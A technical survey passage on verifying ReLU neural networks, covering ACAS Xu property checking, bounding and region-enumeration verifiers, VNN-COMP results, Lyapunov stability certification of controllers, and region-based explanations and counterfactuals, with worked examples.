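Reluplex was a big step forward in 2017. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The ten properties were much harder. Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks the property applies to, in about 11 minutes per network. It proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks, taking 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four and on property 7.

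Proof time rose steeply with the size of the box. Around one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, it took 4 hours.

Some properties were false. Property 2 states that under the conditions of property 1, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The Reluplex team decided that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 states that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network either repeats it or advises "clear of conflict". The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the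 network. Someone who knows the system has to decide whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the network or a badly chosen property.

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard but that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, here by running it through the network. *Reluplex* proves the hard part by turning a well-known puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of yes/no variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. Then a single ReLU neuron can evaluate the clause:

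1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

This equals 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The network then adds up these values for all n clauses. The sum reaches n only if every clause is true, so a fast way to decide whether the network's output can reach n would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The proof still has one gap, because a network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. *Reluplex* uses an expression to exclude the values in between, but that expression also admits 0.5. An easy repair is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero instead. For x from 0 to 1, this holds only at 0 and 1.

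### Carrying exact sets through the layers

SyReNN's method of tracking corners takes a lot of computation in five dimensions, where even a box has 32 corners. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a set by inequalities on the network's inputs and an affine formula that converts those inputs into the values of the current layer. An affine layer changes only the formula. At each neuron, the program checks whether the sum can be positive, negative or both. If it can be both, the program makes two copies of the set. It adds the inequality "sum ≥ 0" to one copy, and it adds "sum ≤ 0" to the other and sets the neuron's output there to zero.

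Take the seven-region network again, and the claim that y1 stays below 2.1 on the square where x1 and x2 run from 0.3 to 1. The proof goes as follows:

1. Start with the inequalities 0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. The three neurons' sums are −x1 + x2 − 0.5, x1 and x2.
2. The sum for h1 ranges from −1.2 to 0.2, so copy the set and split it there. The other two sums are always positive and need no split.
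3. Where h1 is on, y1 = (−x1 + x2 − 0.5) + x1 + x2 = 2x2 − 0.5, which is at most 1.5.
4. Where h1 is off, y1 = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

Both maxima are below 2.1, so the claim holds. Each set that reaches the output belongs to one activation pattern, so the method has to visit every region in the box to prove a property, but it can stop at the first violation.

Bak and colleagues settled properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, 180 cases in total, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. Some of the speedup came from the order in which the program processes the sets. It can advance all the sets together, layer by layer, or follow one set through to the output before returning to the others. Before any other improvements, advancing the sets together settled about 90 cases within ten minutes, and following one set at a time settled about 120. The difference came mainly from false properties,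 where following one set to the output often finds a counterexample early.

### Bounding the scores and splitting the box

Visiting every region is unnecessary if a rough estimate of the scores can prove the property. Bounding methods start with one estimate for the whole box and divide the box only where the estimate is too loose.

In the example, h1 is the only neuron that can be either on or off. Call its sum z. Between z = −1.2 and z = 0.2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so h1 ≤ (z + 1.2)/7. Replacing z by −x1 + x2 − 0.5 and adding x1 + x2 gives

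y1 ≤ 0.1 + (6/7)x1 + (8/7)x2,

which is at most 2.1 on the square. This is better than the 2.2 we get by bounding each neuron separately, but it doesn't quite show that y1 is below 2.1. So cut the square at x1 = 0.65. In the right half, z is at most 1 − 0.65 − 0.5 = −0.15, which means that h1 is off and y1 is at most 2. In the left half, h1 is at most 0.2, x1 at most 0.65 and x2 at most 1, so y1 is at most 1.85. One cut completes the proof.

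The choice of cut can determine whether a proof succeeds. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). Its output can't exceed 1, but repeatedly halving the ranges of x and y never proves this. In a small square of side w in the corner at (1, 1), x can be as large as 1 and y − x as large as w, so the bound is 1 + w. Straight-line bounds like the one above halve the excess, but the bound stays above 1 however small the square is. A single cut along the diagonal y = x is enough to prove the limit, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

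Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, looks for slanted cuts like this one, which force a chosen neuron to be on or off. They compared it on the ACAS Xu properties with ReluVal, which halves one input's range at a time. In one case of property 3, DCut finished with 64 pieces and ReluVal with 33,000. DCut created fewer subproblems in 94% of cases but was faster in only 12%, because it has to solve linear programs for every cut. ReluVal dates from 2018, so these results don't show whether slanted cuts would help the best current tools.

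The best of those is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which uses graphics processors to compute straight-line bounds. For a neuron that can be on or off, the line αz lies on or below the ReLU graph for any slope α between 0 and 1. The program adjusts these slopes to make the final bounds as tight as it can, then splits on neurons where the bounds are still too loose.

α,β-CROWN won the latest edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest in which the organisers run all the verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. These include 186 ACAS Xu problems, with an average time limit of just under two minutes each. A smaller track had two new sets of ACAS Xu problems, and no tool scored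 higher than α,β-CROWN on either.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The contest deducts 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and Vibecheck gave no wrong answers. nnenum grew out of the work of Bak and colleagues and now combines exact sets with quicker approximations. It entered only about half of the benchmarks and solved 1,378 problems, but also gave 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

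Many of the problems need no splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with bounds on the whole input set. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%.

Larger networks are still hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 properties for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for the hardest classifier.

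### Listing regions by crossing their faces

A third approach ignores the property at first and simply lists the regions. It starts in one region, crosses each of its faces into a neighbouring region, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. In the seven-region network, we can start in the triangle, where only h3 is on:

1. The triangle has three walls. Crossing x1 = 0 switches h2 on, crossing x2 = 0 switches h3 off, and crossing x2 = x1 + 0.5 switches h1 on. That makes four regions so far.
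2. The region where h2 and h3 are on also has three walls. One leads back to the triangle. The others lead to the region where only h2 is on and the region where all three neurons are on.
3. From the region where all three neurons are off, crossing x2 = x1 + 0.5 leads to the region where only h1 is on. That is the seventh.
4. All the remaining walls lead to regions already on the list, so the list is complete.

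The search never reaches the impossible pattern, with h1 and h2 on and h3 off, because no region has a face that leads to it. The search also finds every region, because the regions fill the input space and any two are connected by a path through shared faces.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) adapts this search to run on many processor cores at once. The program lists the regions that the first layer creates, then lists the next layer's regions within each of them, and so on. Regions from the same layer never overlap, so different cores can search them independently. After each crossing, the program looks for the largest ball that fits into the new region. If its size is practically zero, there is no region there. Otherwise, the program computes the region's walls and corners.

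The table compares Hyperlyve with two earlier tools, RPM and Relucent (Gaines and Bi). Times are in seconds on a 64-core machine, with a one-hour limit. For comparison, the table also gives the estimate m^p/p! for each network's entire input space.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | m^p/p! | Regions listed | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (steers a taxiing aircraft) | 2 | 1,064 | 566,048 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
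| Stanford Bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 20 billion | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander (a game-playing policy) | 8 | 128 | 1.8 trillion | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (an aerospace control policy) | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

On the aircraft network, Hyperlyve was about 150 times as fast as Relucent and 44 times as fast as RPM. It listed the 6.4 million regions of the Rejoin policy in under 16 minutes. It has no advantage on the smallest lists of regions, and RPM was faster on LunarLander.

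Yarbrough and colleagues count the regions inside a bounded set of inputs but don't state which set they used for each network. For two and three inputs, the counts are close enough to the estimates that they may well cover most of the useful range. The aircraft count can't plausibly cover that much, because some two-dimensional slices of these networks have almost 39,000 regions, and every region in a slice is part of a region in the full space. A count of 39,835 for all five inputs would mean that almost every region crosses a single slice, so it must come from a much smaller box. The counts for the two policies with eight inputs must also come from much smaller boxes, since they are many orders of magnitude below the estimates.

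Listing all the regions of an aircraft network would take far longer than the 8.0 seconds. At about 6,800 regions per second, the rate Hyperlyve achieved on Rejoin, listing 20 billion regions would take 35 days, and doing so for all 45 networks would take more than four years.

### When to list and when to bound

Bounding is the better method when one estimate can settle many regions at once. In the seven-region network, for example, the neurons' outputs are never negative, so the margin h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 − 1 can't fall below −1. This argument covers all seven regions and would work equally well with billions. The ACAS Xu properties often hold with enough slack for estimates like this to prove them, at least after some splitting.

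Listing the regions is more attractive when there are few of them and the property is hard to check even when the network's formula is known. Yarbrough and colleagues study such a case, where proving that a physical system is stable means checking a property that combines a network with the system's nonlinear equations of motion. Bounding the two together gives loose estimates. Within a single region the network is affine, which leaves only the equations of motion to bound.

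For a robot arm described by four variables, where the network had about 3,000 regions, Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both reached the one-hour limit. For epidemic models with seven to ten variables, where each network had fewer than 200 regions, Hyperlyve needed just over 3 seconds and the other two again ran out of time. But on a network with only three variables and nearly 11,000 regions, Vibecheck was faster, at 8.4 seconds against Hyperlyve's 11.7. Which method is better therefore depends on how many regions the network has in the box and how much easier the problem becomes inside each one, not on the number of inputs alone.

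A list also gives more than a yes or no answer. Suppose we want the seven-region network to select the first action everywhere on the square from 0 to 1. A verifier might return the counterexample (0.1, 0.1) and stop. With the list, we can solve for all the failures. They lie in the region where h2 and h3 are on and the margin is 2x1 + 2x2 − 1, and they fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which is an eighth of the square. We can also find the largest error, a margin of −1 at the origin, and reuse the list to check any other property on the same square.

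This extra information would be useful for a case like property 2, where 35 networks failed and people had to judge whether the failures mattered. Unlike a single counterexample, the complete failing set can show whether the fault covers a small part of the box or most of it. It would also show which speeds and directions are involved. Failures from many regions are also useful for retraining. In one early test of a faulty network, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a first counterexample in about 2 seconds. Hyperlyve went on to find 221 in under 12 seconds, one from each region that broke the property.

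For the aircraft networks, it makes sense to prove most of the input range safe by bounding, then list the regions only in the small boxes where bounding finds a violation or is inconclusive.

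## Proving that a neural network controller is stable

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but a controller acts on a physical system repeatedly, and each action changes the state it reads next. For example, an inverted pendulum is a pole kept upright by a motor at its base. The network reads the pole's angle and angular velocity and returns an acceleration for the motor. Even if we prove that every output pushes the pole back towards upright, the controller can still fail. The pushes may be too weak to stop the pole from falling, or so strong that it swings a little further past upright each time.

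### Following the possible states step by step

The most direct test is to follow all the possible states forward in time. Suppose a system with one variable x multiplies it by 1.5 at every step, and the controller adds −ReLU(x). The next state is then 1.5x − ReLU(x), so each step halves positive values and multiplies negative values by 1.5. Suppose also that x can start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The possible states run from −0.15 to 0.05 after one step, from −0.225 to 0.025 after two, and from −0.3375 to 0.0125 after three. The lower end reaches about −0.506 after the fourth step, which breaks the requirement, so a test of only three steps would miss the failure.

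Sotoudeh and Thakur did the same for three controllers with two state variables each. They modelled the physical system's next state as an affine function of its current state and the controller's action, and replaced the controllers' smooth activation function, tanh, with three straight pieces. This makes one step of the whole system piecewise linear. At each step, their program cuts the set of possible states along the boundaries of the linear regions, moves the corners of each piece using that piece's affine function, and checks whether any resulting polygon crosses the safety limit. The pendulum's angle and angular velocity both start between −0.35 and 0.35 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

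The table shows how many steps the program covered in an hour, compared with Reluplex.

| Controller | Exact polygons | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (found a violation) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Reluplex has to start again from the first step every time the test is extended, whereas the polygon method continues from the polygons it computed for the previous step. The pendulum controller kept every starting state safe for 50 steps but failed on the 51st, and finding this failure took about 30 minutes. The test found no violation for the other two controllers within the one-hour limit, but it only reached step 25 for one and step 13 for the other. It can prove safety for all future steps only if all the possible states return to a set it has already checked.

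### A quantity that always falls

A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. We can be sure of this without tracing its path, because its energy keeps falling and is lowest at the bottom. A Lyapunov function extends this argument to systems where the right "energy" isn't obvious.

Let x be the state, measured so that the target is at the origin, and let f(x) be the rate at which each state variable changes, with the controller's action included. A function V is a Lyapunov function on some domain if

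1. V(0) = 0,
2. V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the domain, and
3. ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 everywhere except at the origin.

Here ∇V is the list of V's slopes, one for each variable, so the third condition means that V falls as the system moves. There is no general method for finding such a function, so researchers train neural networks to represent one. A network that meets the conditions at a million sampled states may still violate them at states between the samples, so researchers need a proof that the conditions hold there too.

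Hyperlyve, whose region-listing algorithm was much faster than competing algorithms on the aircraft network, was built for this purpose. Yarbrough and colleagues use it to train and check a ReLU network that serves as V. The controller is part of f, so it doesn't have to be a ReLU network, and the two neural controllers in their tests use tanh.

One of their test systems shows how the check works:

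dx1/dt = −x1 + x1x2, dx2/dt = −x2.

The system settles at the origin from every starting state, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. We can instead try V = |x1| + |x2| on the square where both variables run from −3 to 3. This is a ReLU network with four neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its linear regions are the four quarters of the square.

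In the upper right quarter, V = x1 + x2. Its values at the corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) are 0, 3, 3 and 6, so V is positive everywhere in this quarter except at the origin. Both slopes are 1, so V changes at the rate (−x1 + x1x2) − x2. At (3, 3) this rate is 6 − 3 = 3, so V is rising there and the candidate fails.

The failure suggests giving x2 more weight. With V = |x1| + 3|x2|, the rate in the same quarter is −x1 + x1x2 − 3x2, which is −3 at (3, 0), −9 at (0, 3), −3 at (3, 3) and 0 at the origin. For this particular formula, the rate at any point in the quarter is a weighted average of the rates at its four corners, so it is negative everywhere except at the origin. In the lower right quarter, where x2 is negative, the rate is −x1 + x1x2 + 3x2, and none of the three terms is positive. The left half mirrors the right half, so the new V passes on the whole square.

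Both checks are easy because V is affine on each piece. To check positivity, it is enough to evaluate V at the corners. For the decrease, V's slopes are constant on each piece, so the only nonlinear part is the system's own equations.

### Training, checking and retraining

Hyperlyve starts by training V on sampled states, with a penalty for breaking any of the three conditions. It then lists the regions and checks each one. Every region that fails supplies a counterexample. When the decrease condition fails, the program searches nearby for a state with a larger violation, which is more useful for training. It adds these states and a fresh sample to the training data and trains again, repeating the process until no region fails. In an early round on the system above, now on a square from −10 to 10, a candidate with eight neurons had 16 regions, ten of which failed.

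V is affine within each region, so it has no isolated lowest point inside one. It can therefore be zero at the origin and positive all around it only if the origin is a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues guarantee this by fixing the first layer's biases at zero, which makes all of that layer's switching boundaries pass through the origin. They also shift V after each round so that V(0) = 0.

V's slope changes abruptly at the creases where regions meet. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the interiors of the regions is enough. If V falls everywhere inside the regions, it can't rise on a crease. The system could then avoid settling only by circling forever along creases at a constant value of V, but that path would have sharp corners, which a smooth system can't follow.

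For most systems the decrease is not as simple as in the example, so Hyperlyve computes a straight-line upper bound on it and splits the region's surrounding box if the bound is too loose. The bound can be loose because the regions have slanted sides and the bounding software works on boxes, which include points outside the region. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for a spacecraft approaching a dock, where the allowed positions form an octagon with a small square cut out of the middle. In one check, the bound had to be negative to prove that the craft respects its speed limit. Its highest value over the surrounding box was +23.1, at a corner outside the octagon. A few small linear programs found that its highest value over the allowed states was −0.82, so the check passed without any splitting. On the hardest region in the paper's tests, this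 refinement reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 47.

These certified bounds are fairly new. In the first version of Hyperlyve, from May 2026, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues searched for the highest rate in each region by sampling, which could miss a violation.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking positivity and checking the decrease are both co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, as it is for properties of a network alone. Positivity is quick to check once we have the corners, so the hard part is finding them, but the decrease can be hard to check even inside one region. To prove this, they take any quadratic function on a set with flat faces, make all of V's slopes equal to 1 there, and choose equations of motion that add up to the quadratic. V then changes at a rate equal to the quadratic, and Murty and Kabadi had shown in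 1987 that deciding whether a quadratic reaches zero on such a set is NP-complete.

### Results on arms, pendulums and epidemics

Yarbrough and colleagues compared the full loop of training and checking with three other methods. FOSSIL trains a network whose activation function is squaring, so its V is a polynomial. LyZNet combines a quadratic function with a neural one. Both use a general-purpose solver for the proof. The third method, from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), first estimates the set of starting states that lead to the target, then uses α,β-CROWN for the proof. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

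| System | Variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system with no polynomial V, x1 up to 10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| The same, x1 up to 100 | 2 | over 1 hour | 175 | over 1 hour | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations, in a non-chaotic setting | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | error | 3,194 |
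| Epidemic in 3 places | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic in 7 places | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic in 10 places | 10 | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 77 |

FOSSIL was faster on the smallest epidemic models. It also found a polynomial for the first system, which doesn't contradict the theorem about the whole plane. Hyperlyve was the fastest on everything else and the only method to finish on the arm. Unlike some of the other methods, it can't yet train controllers, so the comparison used controllers that were already trained.

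The arm has two joint angles and two angular velocities, each within π/8 of the target. Its controller has four layers of 64 neurons. Checking the final V took the 143 seconds mentioned earlier, so most of the 3,194 seconds went to training and to checking candidates that failed. A candidate from late in training had a violation in only one region. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck didn't find it within an hour. All three found a first violation in an early candidate within 3 seconds.

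The epidemic models have no controller. Each variable is the infected share of the population in one place, and the proof shows that the infection dies out. The V for ten places had only 107 regions, whereas the sum of the absolute values of ten variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, one for each combination of signs. Infected shares are never negative, so only one of those combinations matters here. A system that can deviate from its target in every direction would probably need many more regions, so this result doesn't mean that Hyperlyve can handle a ten-variable robot.

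### Working backwards from the target

Training may fail to find a Lyapunov function even where one exists. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, avoid the search by computing safe starting states directly. They describe one time step of the system with a ReLU network, list the network's regions, and look for resting points in each. In a region where the step is x → Cx + d, they do this by solving the linear equations x = Cx + d. The resting point is stable if repeated multiplication by C shrinks every deviation to zero.

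Standard methods for linear systems give a small set around a stable resting point. States that start in this set stay in it and converge to the point. The program then works backwards to find the states that enter the set one step later. If the set is defined by Ax ≤ b and the next state is Cx + d, these states satisfy A(Cx + d) ≤ b. These inequalities are also linear, and the program solves them in every region. Each repetition adds states that need one more step to reach the small set. If the program has to stop early, the set it has found so far is still valid.

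On a model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, the network had 248 regions, and the safe set grew close to the true one within 30 steps. Ten steps combined have 33,946 regions, but the program had to visit only 2,735 of them. This network is continuously invertible, so the states that lead into a connected set also form a connected set. The program could therefore search outwards from regions already known to be part of the answer, which cut the time from 16 minutes to one minute.

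For a pendulum with a limited motor, Vincent and Schwager computed a different kind of set, which contains every state from which some sequence of allowed torques keeps the pendulum within bounds forever. The bounds don't let it pass through the straight-down position. The computation took 10 hours and gave 958 polygons in three separate pieces. In the middle piece, the motor can stop the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the other two, it can hold the pendulum on one side of the bottom but can't lift it back to upright. No controller can keep the pendulum within bounds from a state outside this set, but the set doesn't show that a particular controller works.

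The largest example was an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. The combined network had 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list, though Hyperlyve is now far faster on a related network. The list revealed two stable resting points and an unstable one, so where the aircraft settles depends on where it starts. No Lyapunov function can exist on a domain that includes both stable points, since its value would have to keep falling at a point where the state doesn't change. Without the list, someone trying to train one would see training fail but not know why.

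### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs concern a model of the physical system. Sotoudeh and Thakur's model is affine, although the pull of gravity on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle. Vincent and Schwager's models are networks trained to imitate the equations of motion, so the safe sets are proven only for those networks. A stability benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include in VNN-COMP also replaces the physics of a quadcopter with a small ReLU network. Hyperlyve uses the smooth equations directly, which removes one source of error. But someone still has to choose the arm's masses and lengths, and in the equations the controller acts continuously, whereas a real one updates at intervals.

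The domain is also bounded, and this restricts the result more than it may seem. Take V = |x1| + 3|x2| again, which passed every check on the square from −3 to 3. At (3, 3), V is falling, but x1 is growing at a rate of 6, so the system immediately leaves the square and enters an area where nobody has checked V. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*

(2024) therefore guarantees convergence only from states where V is below some threshold, set low enough that all of these states lie inside the domain. Because V can't rise, the system can't cross the threshold and leave the domain. In the example, the highest usable threshold is 3, and the states below it form a diamond with corners at (±3, 0) and (0, ±1), which covers a sixth of the square.

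Yarbrough and colleagues say they certify the whole domain, and count this as an advantage over LyZNet and the two-stage method, which certify a smaller set of starting states. The whole domain is indeed certified for the epidemic models, because an infected share can't leave the range from 0 to 1. For the other systems, proving that V satisfies the Lyapunov conditions everywhere in a box doesn't show that every start in the box reaches the target, so the times in the table aren't all for proving the same guarantee.

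Hyperlyve also leaves out a cube around the origin, extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction. The system stands still at the origin, so V's rate of change there is zero and no valid upper bound on it can be negative. The proof therefore shows that the system gets extremely close to the target, but not that it comes to rest there. For a joint angle in radians, 10⁻⁶ is too small to matter in most machines. FOSSIL leaves out about 10⁻⁴ and LyZNet about 10⁻², which for an angle is more than half a degree.

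Hyperlyve's proofs assume that the controller knows the exact state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also covers the case where the controller receives only partial measurements and a second network estimates the rest. The estimation errors then become extra state variables, which doubles the number of dimensions the proof must cover. In the runway example, Vincent and Schwager used a network that produces a small camera image from the aircraft's position and heading. Their safe sets hold for those images, but a shadow or a wet patch on a real runway could make the controller steer differently.

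## Explaining a single decision by the region it falls in

A proof of stability covers every state in a domain, but someone supervising a controller may only want to know why it chose one action at one moment. The linear region around the input can be used to explain that choice directly from the network. Engineers often instead train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and use that model to explain the decision. However, the simpler model usually performs worse than the network and may not reach its decisions in the same way.

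### Why this action

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a program that answers the question "why this action?" in three steps:

1. Write down the inequalities of the region around the input, one for each neuron.
2. Add an inequality for each of the other actions, requiring the chosen action to score higher.
3. Remove every inequality that the others already imply.

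Step 3 uses linear programming to test the inequalities one at a time, checking whether any point that satisfies the others can violate the one being tested. If none can, that inequality is redundant and is removed. The inequalities that remain are the explanation.

At the input (0.4, 0.3), the seven-region network has h2 and h3 on and a margin of 0.4, so it selects the first action. The region's inequalities are x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5, and the first action scores higher where x1 + x2 > 0.5. The program drops x1 > 0 because the other three inequalities imply it, but it can't drop any of those three. The explanation is then that the network selects the first action because x2 > 0, x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5 and x1 + x2 > 0.5.

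This is correct for every input that satisfies the three inequalities, but only the last one has much to do with the choice. The other two mark where the formula stops applying. If x2 falls below zero or rises above x1 + 0.5, the input enters another region, but just across either boundary the network still selects the first action. The result, which Woods and colleagues call "minimally complete", is minimal only as a description of the region.

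For an aircraft network, the program would start with 304 inequalities, 300 for the neurons and four for the other advisories. Woods and colleagues warn that an explanation's length grows in proportion to the number of neurons. That is true before step 3, but the bound that Gaines and Bi proved implies that a region with five inputs has at most ten walls on average. The average explanation would then have at most 14 inequalities, though regions that contain real data may have more. Each inequality involves a weighted sum of a distance, two angles and two speeds, so even 14 would be of little use to a pilot.

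Woods and colleagues also suggest describing the region by the lowest and highest value of each input, which can be found from its corners. These ranges are much easier to read, but they are no longer exact. In the example region, the network selects the second action in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), where both inputs range from 0 to 0.5. Those ranges describe a square, and the network selects the first action in the other half of it, for example at (0.4, 0.4).

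Woods and colleagues have released code but report no experiments. They give no explanation lengths or running times for trained policies, and they haven't asked users to judge the explanations, which they describe as "arguably not very satisfying". They want feedback from users and regulators, for instance in shipping.

### Why not another action

To explain why the network did not select some other action, the program first checks whether the network could select that action anywhere in the same region. If it could, the explanation is the inequality between the two actions' scores. For example, at (0.4, 0.3), the network doesn't select the second action because 2x1 + 2x2 − 1 > 0.

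If the other action never occurs in the region, the program switches one neuron at a time in the activation pattern and checks each resulting region, then tries all pairs of neurons, and so on. It stops at the first region where the other action occurs and returns the inequalities of the neurons it switched.

At (−0.1, −0.1), all three neurons are off. The margin is −1 throughout the region containing this point, so the network never chooses the first action there. The table shows three regions where the network can choose that action, along with the closest point to (−0.1, −0.1) at which it would switch to it.

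| Neurons switched on | Reason the program would return | Closest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5 | (−1.5, 0) | 1.40 |
| h2 | x1 ≤ 0 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.60 |
| h2 and h3 | x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.49 |

If the program tries the neurons in order, it stops at h1 and returns the reason in the first row, although that region requires the largest change to the inputs. If it tried h2 first, it would return a different reason. In either order, it would never reach the region in the third row, which requires the smallest change to the inputs, because getting there means switching two neurons. The number of switched neurons is a poor measure of how much the inputs have to change.

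The reasons are also incomplete. If someone is told that the cause was x1 ≤ 0, they might raise x1 to 0.1, but the network would still select the second action because x1 also has to pass 0.5. To be useful, the explanation would have to include the inequality between the scores in the new region.

The search can also be slow. With 300 neurons, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples to try, and each requires solving a linear program. If the search crossed only the real walls, as Hyperlyve does, it would have about ten candidates per region on average in an aircraft network.

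### The smallest change that alters the decision

The closest point in the table's last row is a counterfactual, an input near the original one that gets a different decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. *PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) finds this point exactly. Its program lists all the network's regions and cuts them along the decision boundary, so that each piece has a single label. It then finds the point closest to the original input among all the pieces with the desired label. No counterfactual can be closer, because the list includes every region.

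On networks with three layers of seven neurons, trained on census data or on loans from the online lender Lending Club, the exact method found a counterfactual for every query. Each took about 64 seconds on the census data and 42 seconds on the loan data. On the census data, a popular approximate method found counterfactuals more than ten times as far away on average. A variant of the exact method that searches only regions containing real data points took about half a second and matched the exact method's average distance on both datasets.

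However, the closest counterfactual is often bad advice. On the Lending Club data, it changed 64 features on average, most of them presumably by tiny amounts, since the total distance was only 0.015. An applicant can't realistically act on 64 tiny changes, and some features are yes/no answers that can't change slightly. A variant that changed only about three features succeeded for 87% of the applicants, but the average distance rose to 2.1.

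Exact counterfactuals are also fragile, because they lie right on the decision boundary. When Villani and colleagues shifted them slightly at random, only about half kept the new label. Moving each point a little further past the boundary raised this to about 99%, but the points were then no longer the smallest changes that produce the new label.

Larger networks have too many regions to list, so Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, search only a few nearby regions that contain real people with the desired outcome. On networks with six layers of 200 neurons, searching five such regions took 15 to 19 seconds per query, whereas exact optimisation over the whole network reached the one-minute limit. This search can miss the closest counterfactual, but its results tend to resemble real cases. Limiting the changes to two features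 also increased the average distance much less here, from 0.36 to 0.45 on census data with 50 neurons per layer. These averages come from only 20 people per dataset.

### Exact but unhelpful

The main argument for region-based explanations is that they are faithful to the network. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, contrast them with LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that estimate each feature's influence by varying the input. These estimates can change with the random seed. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, point to an attack that can hide a model's bias from both tools. A region's affine formula has neither problem, and Barua and colleagues used it to exactly reproduce every prediction of their small test networks.

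That result shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that the formula is a good explanation. Barua and colleagues say that developers can use the formula to calculate the exact effect of changing any feature, but this works only while the input stays in its region. At (0.4, 0.3), the formula for the margin is 2x1 + 2x2 − 1. If we lower x1 to −0.7, the formula gives −1.8, which would mean the network selects the second action. The true margin is 0.1, so the network still selects the first. Finding the effect of a large change therefore requires running the network again.

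Nearly identical inputs in neighbouring regions can also have contradictory explanations. At (0.05, 0.6) and (−0.05, 0.6), the seven-region network selects the first action with the same margin, 0.35, but raising x1 increases the margin at the first point and lowers it at the second. If x1 were a feature of a loan application, two almost identical applicants would get exact but opposite explanations of its effect.

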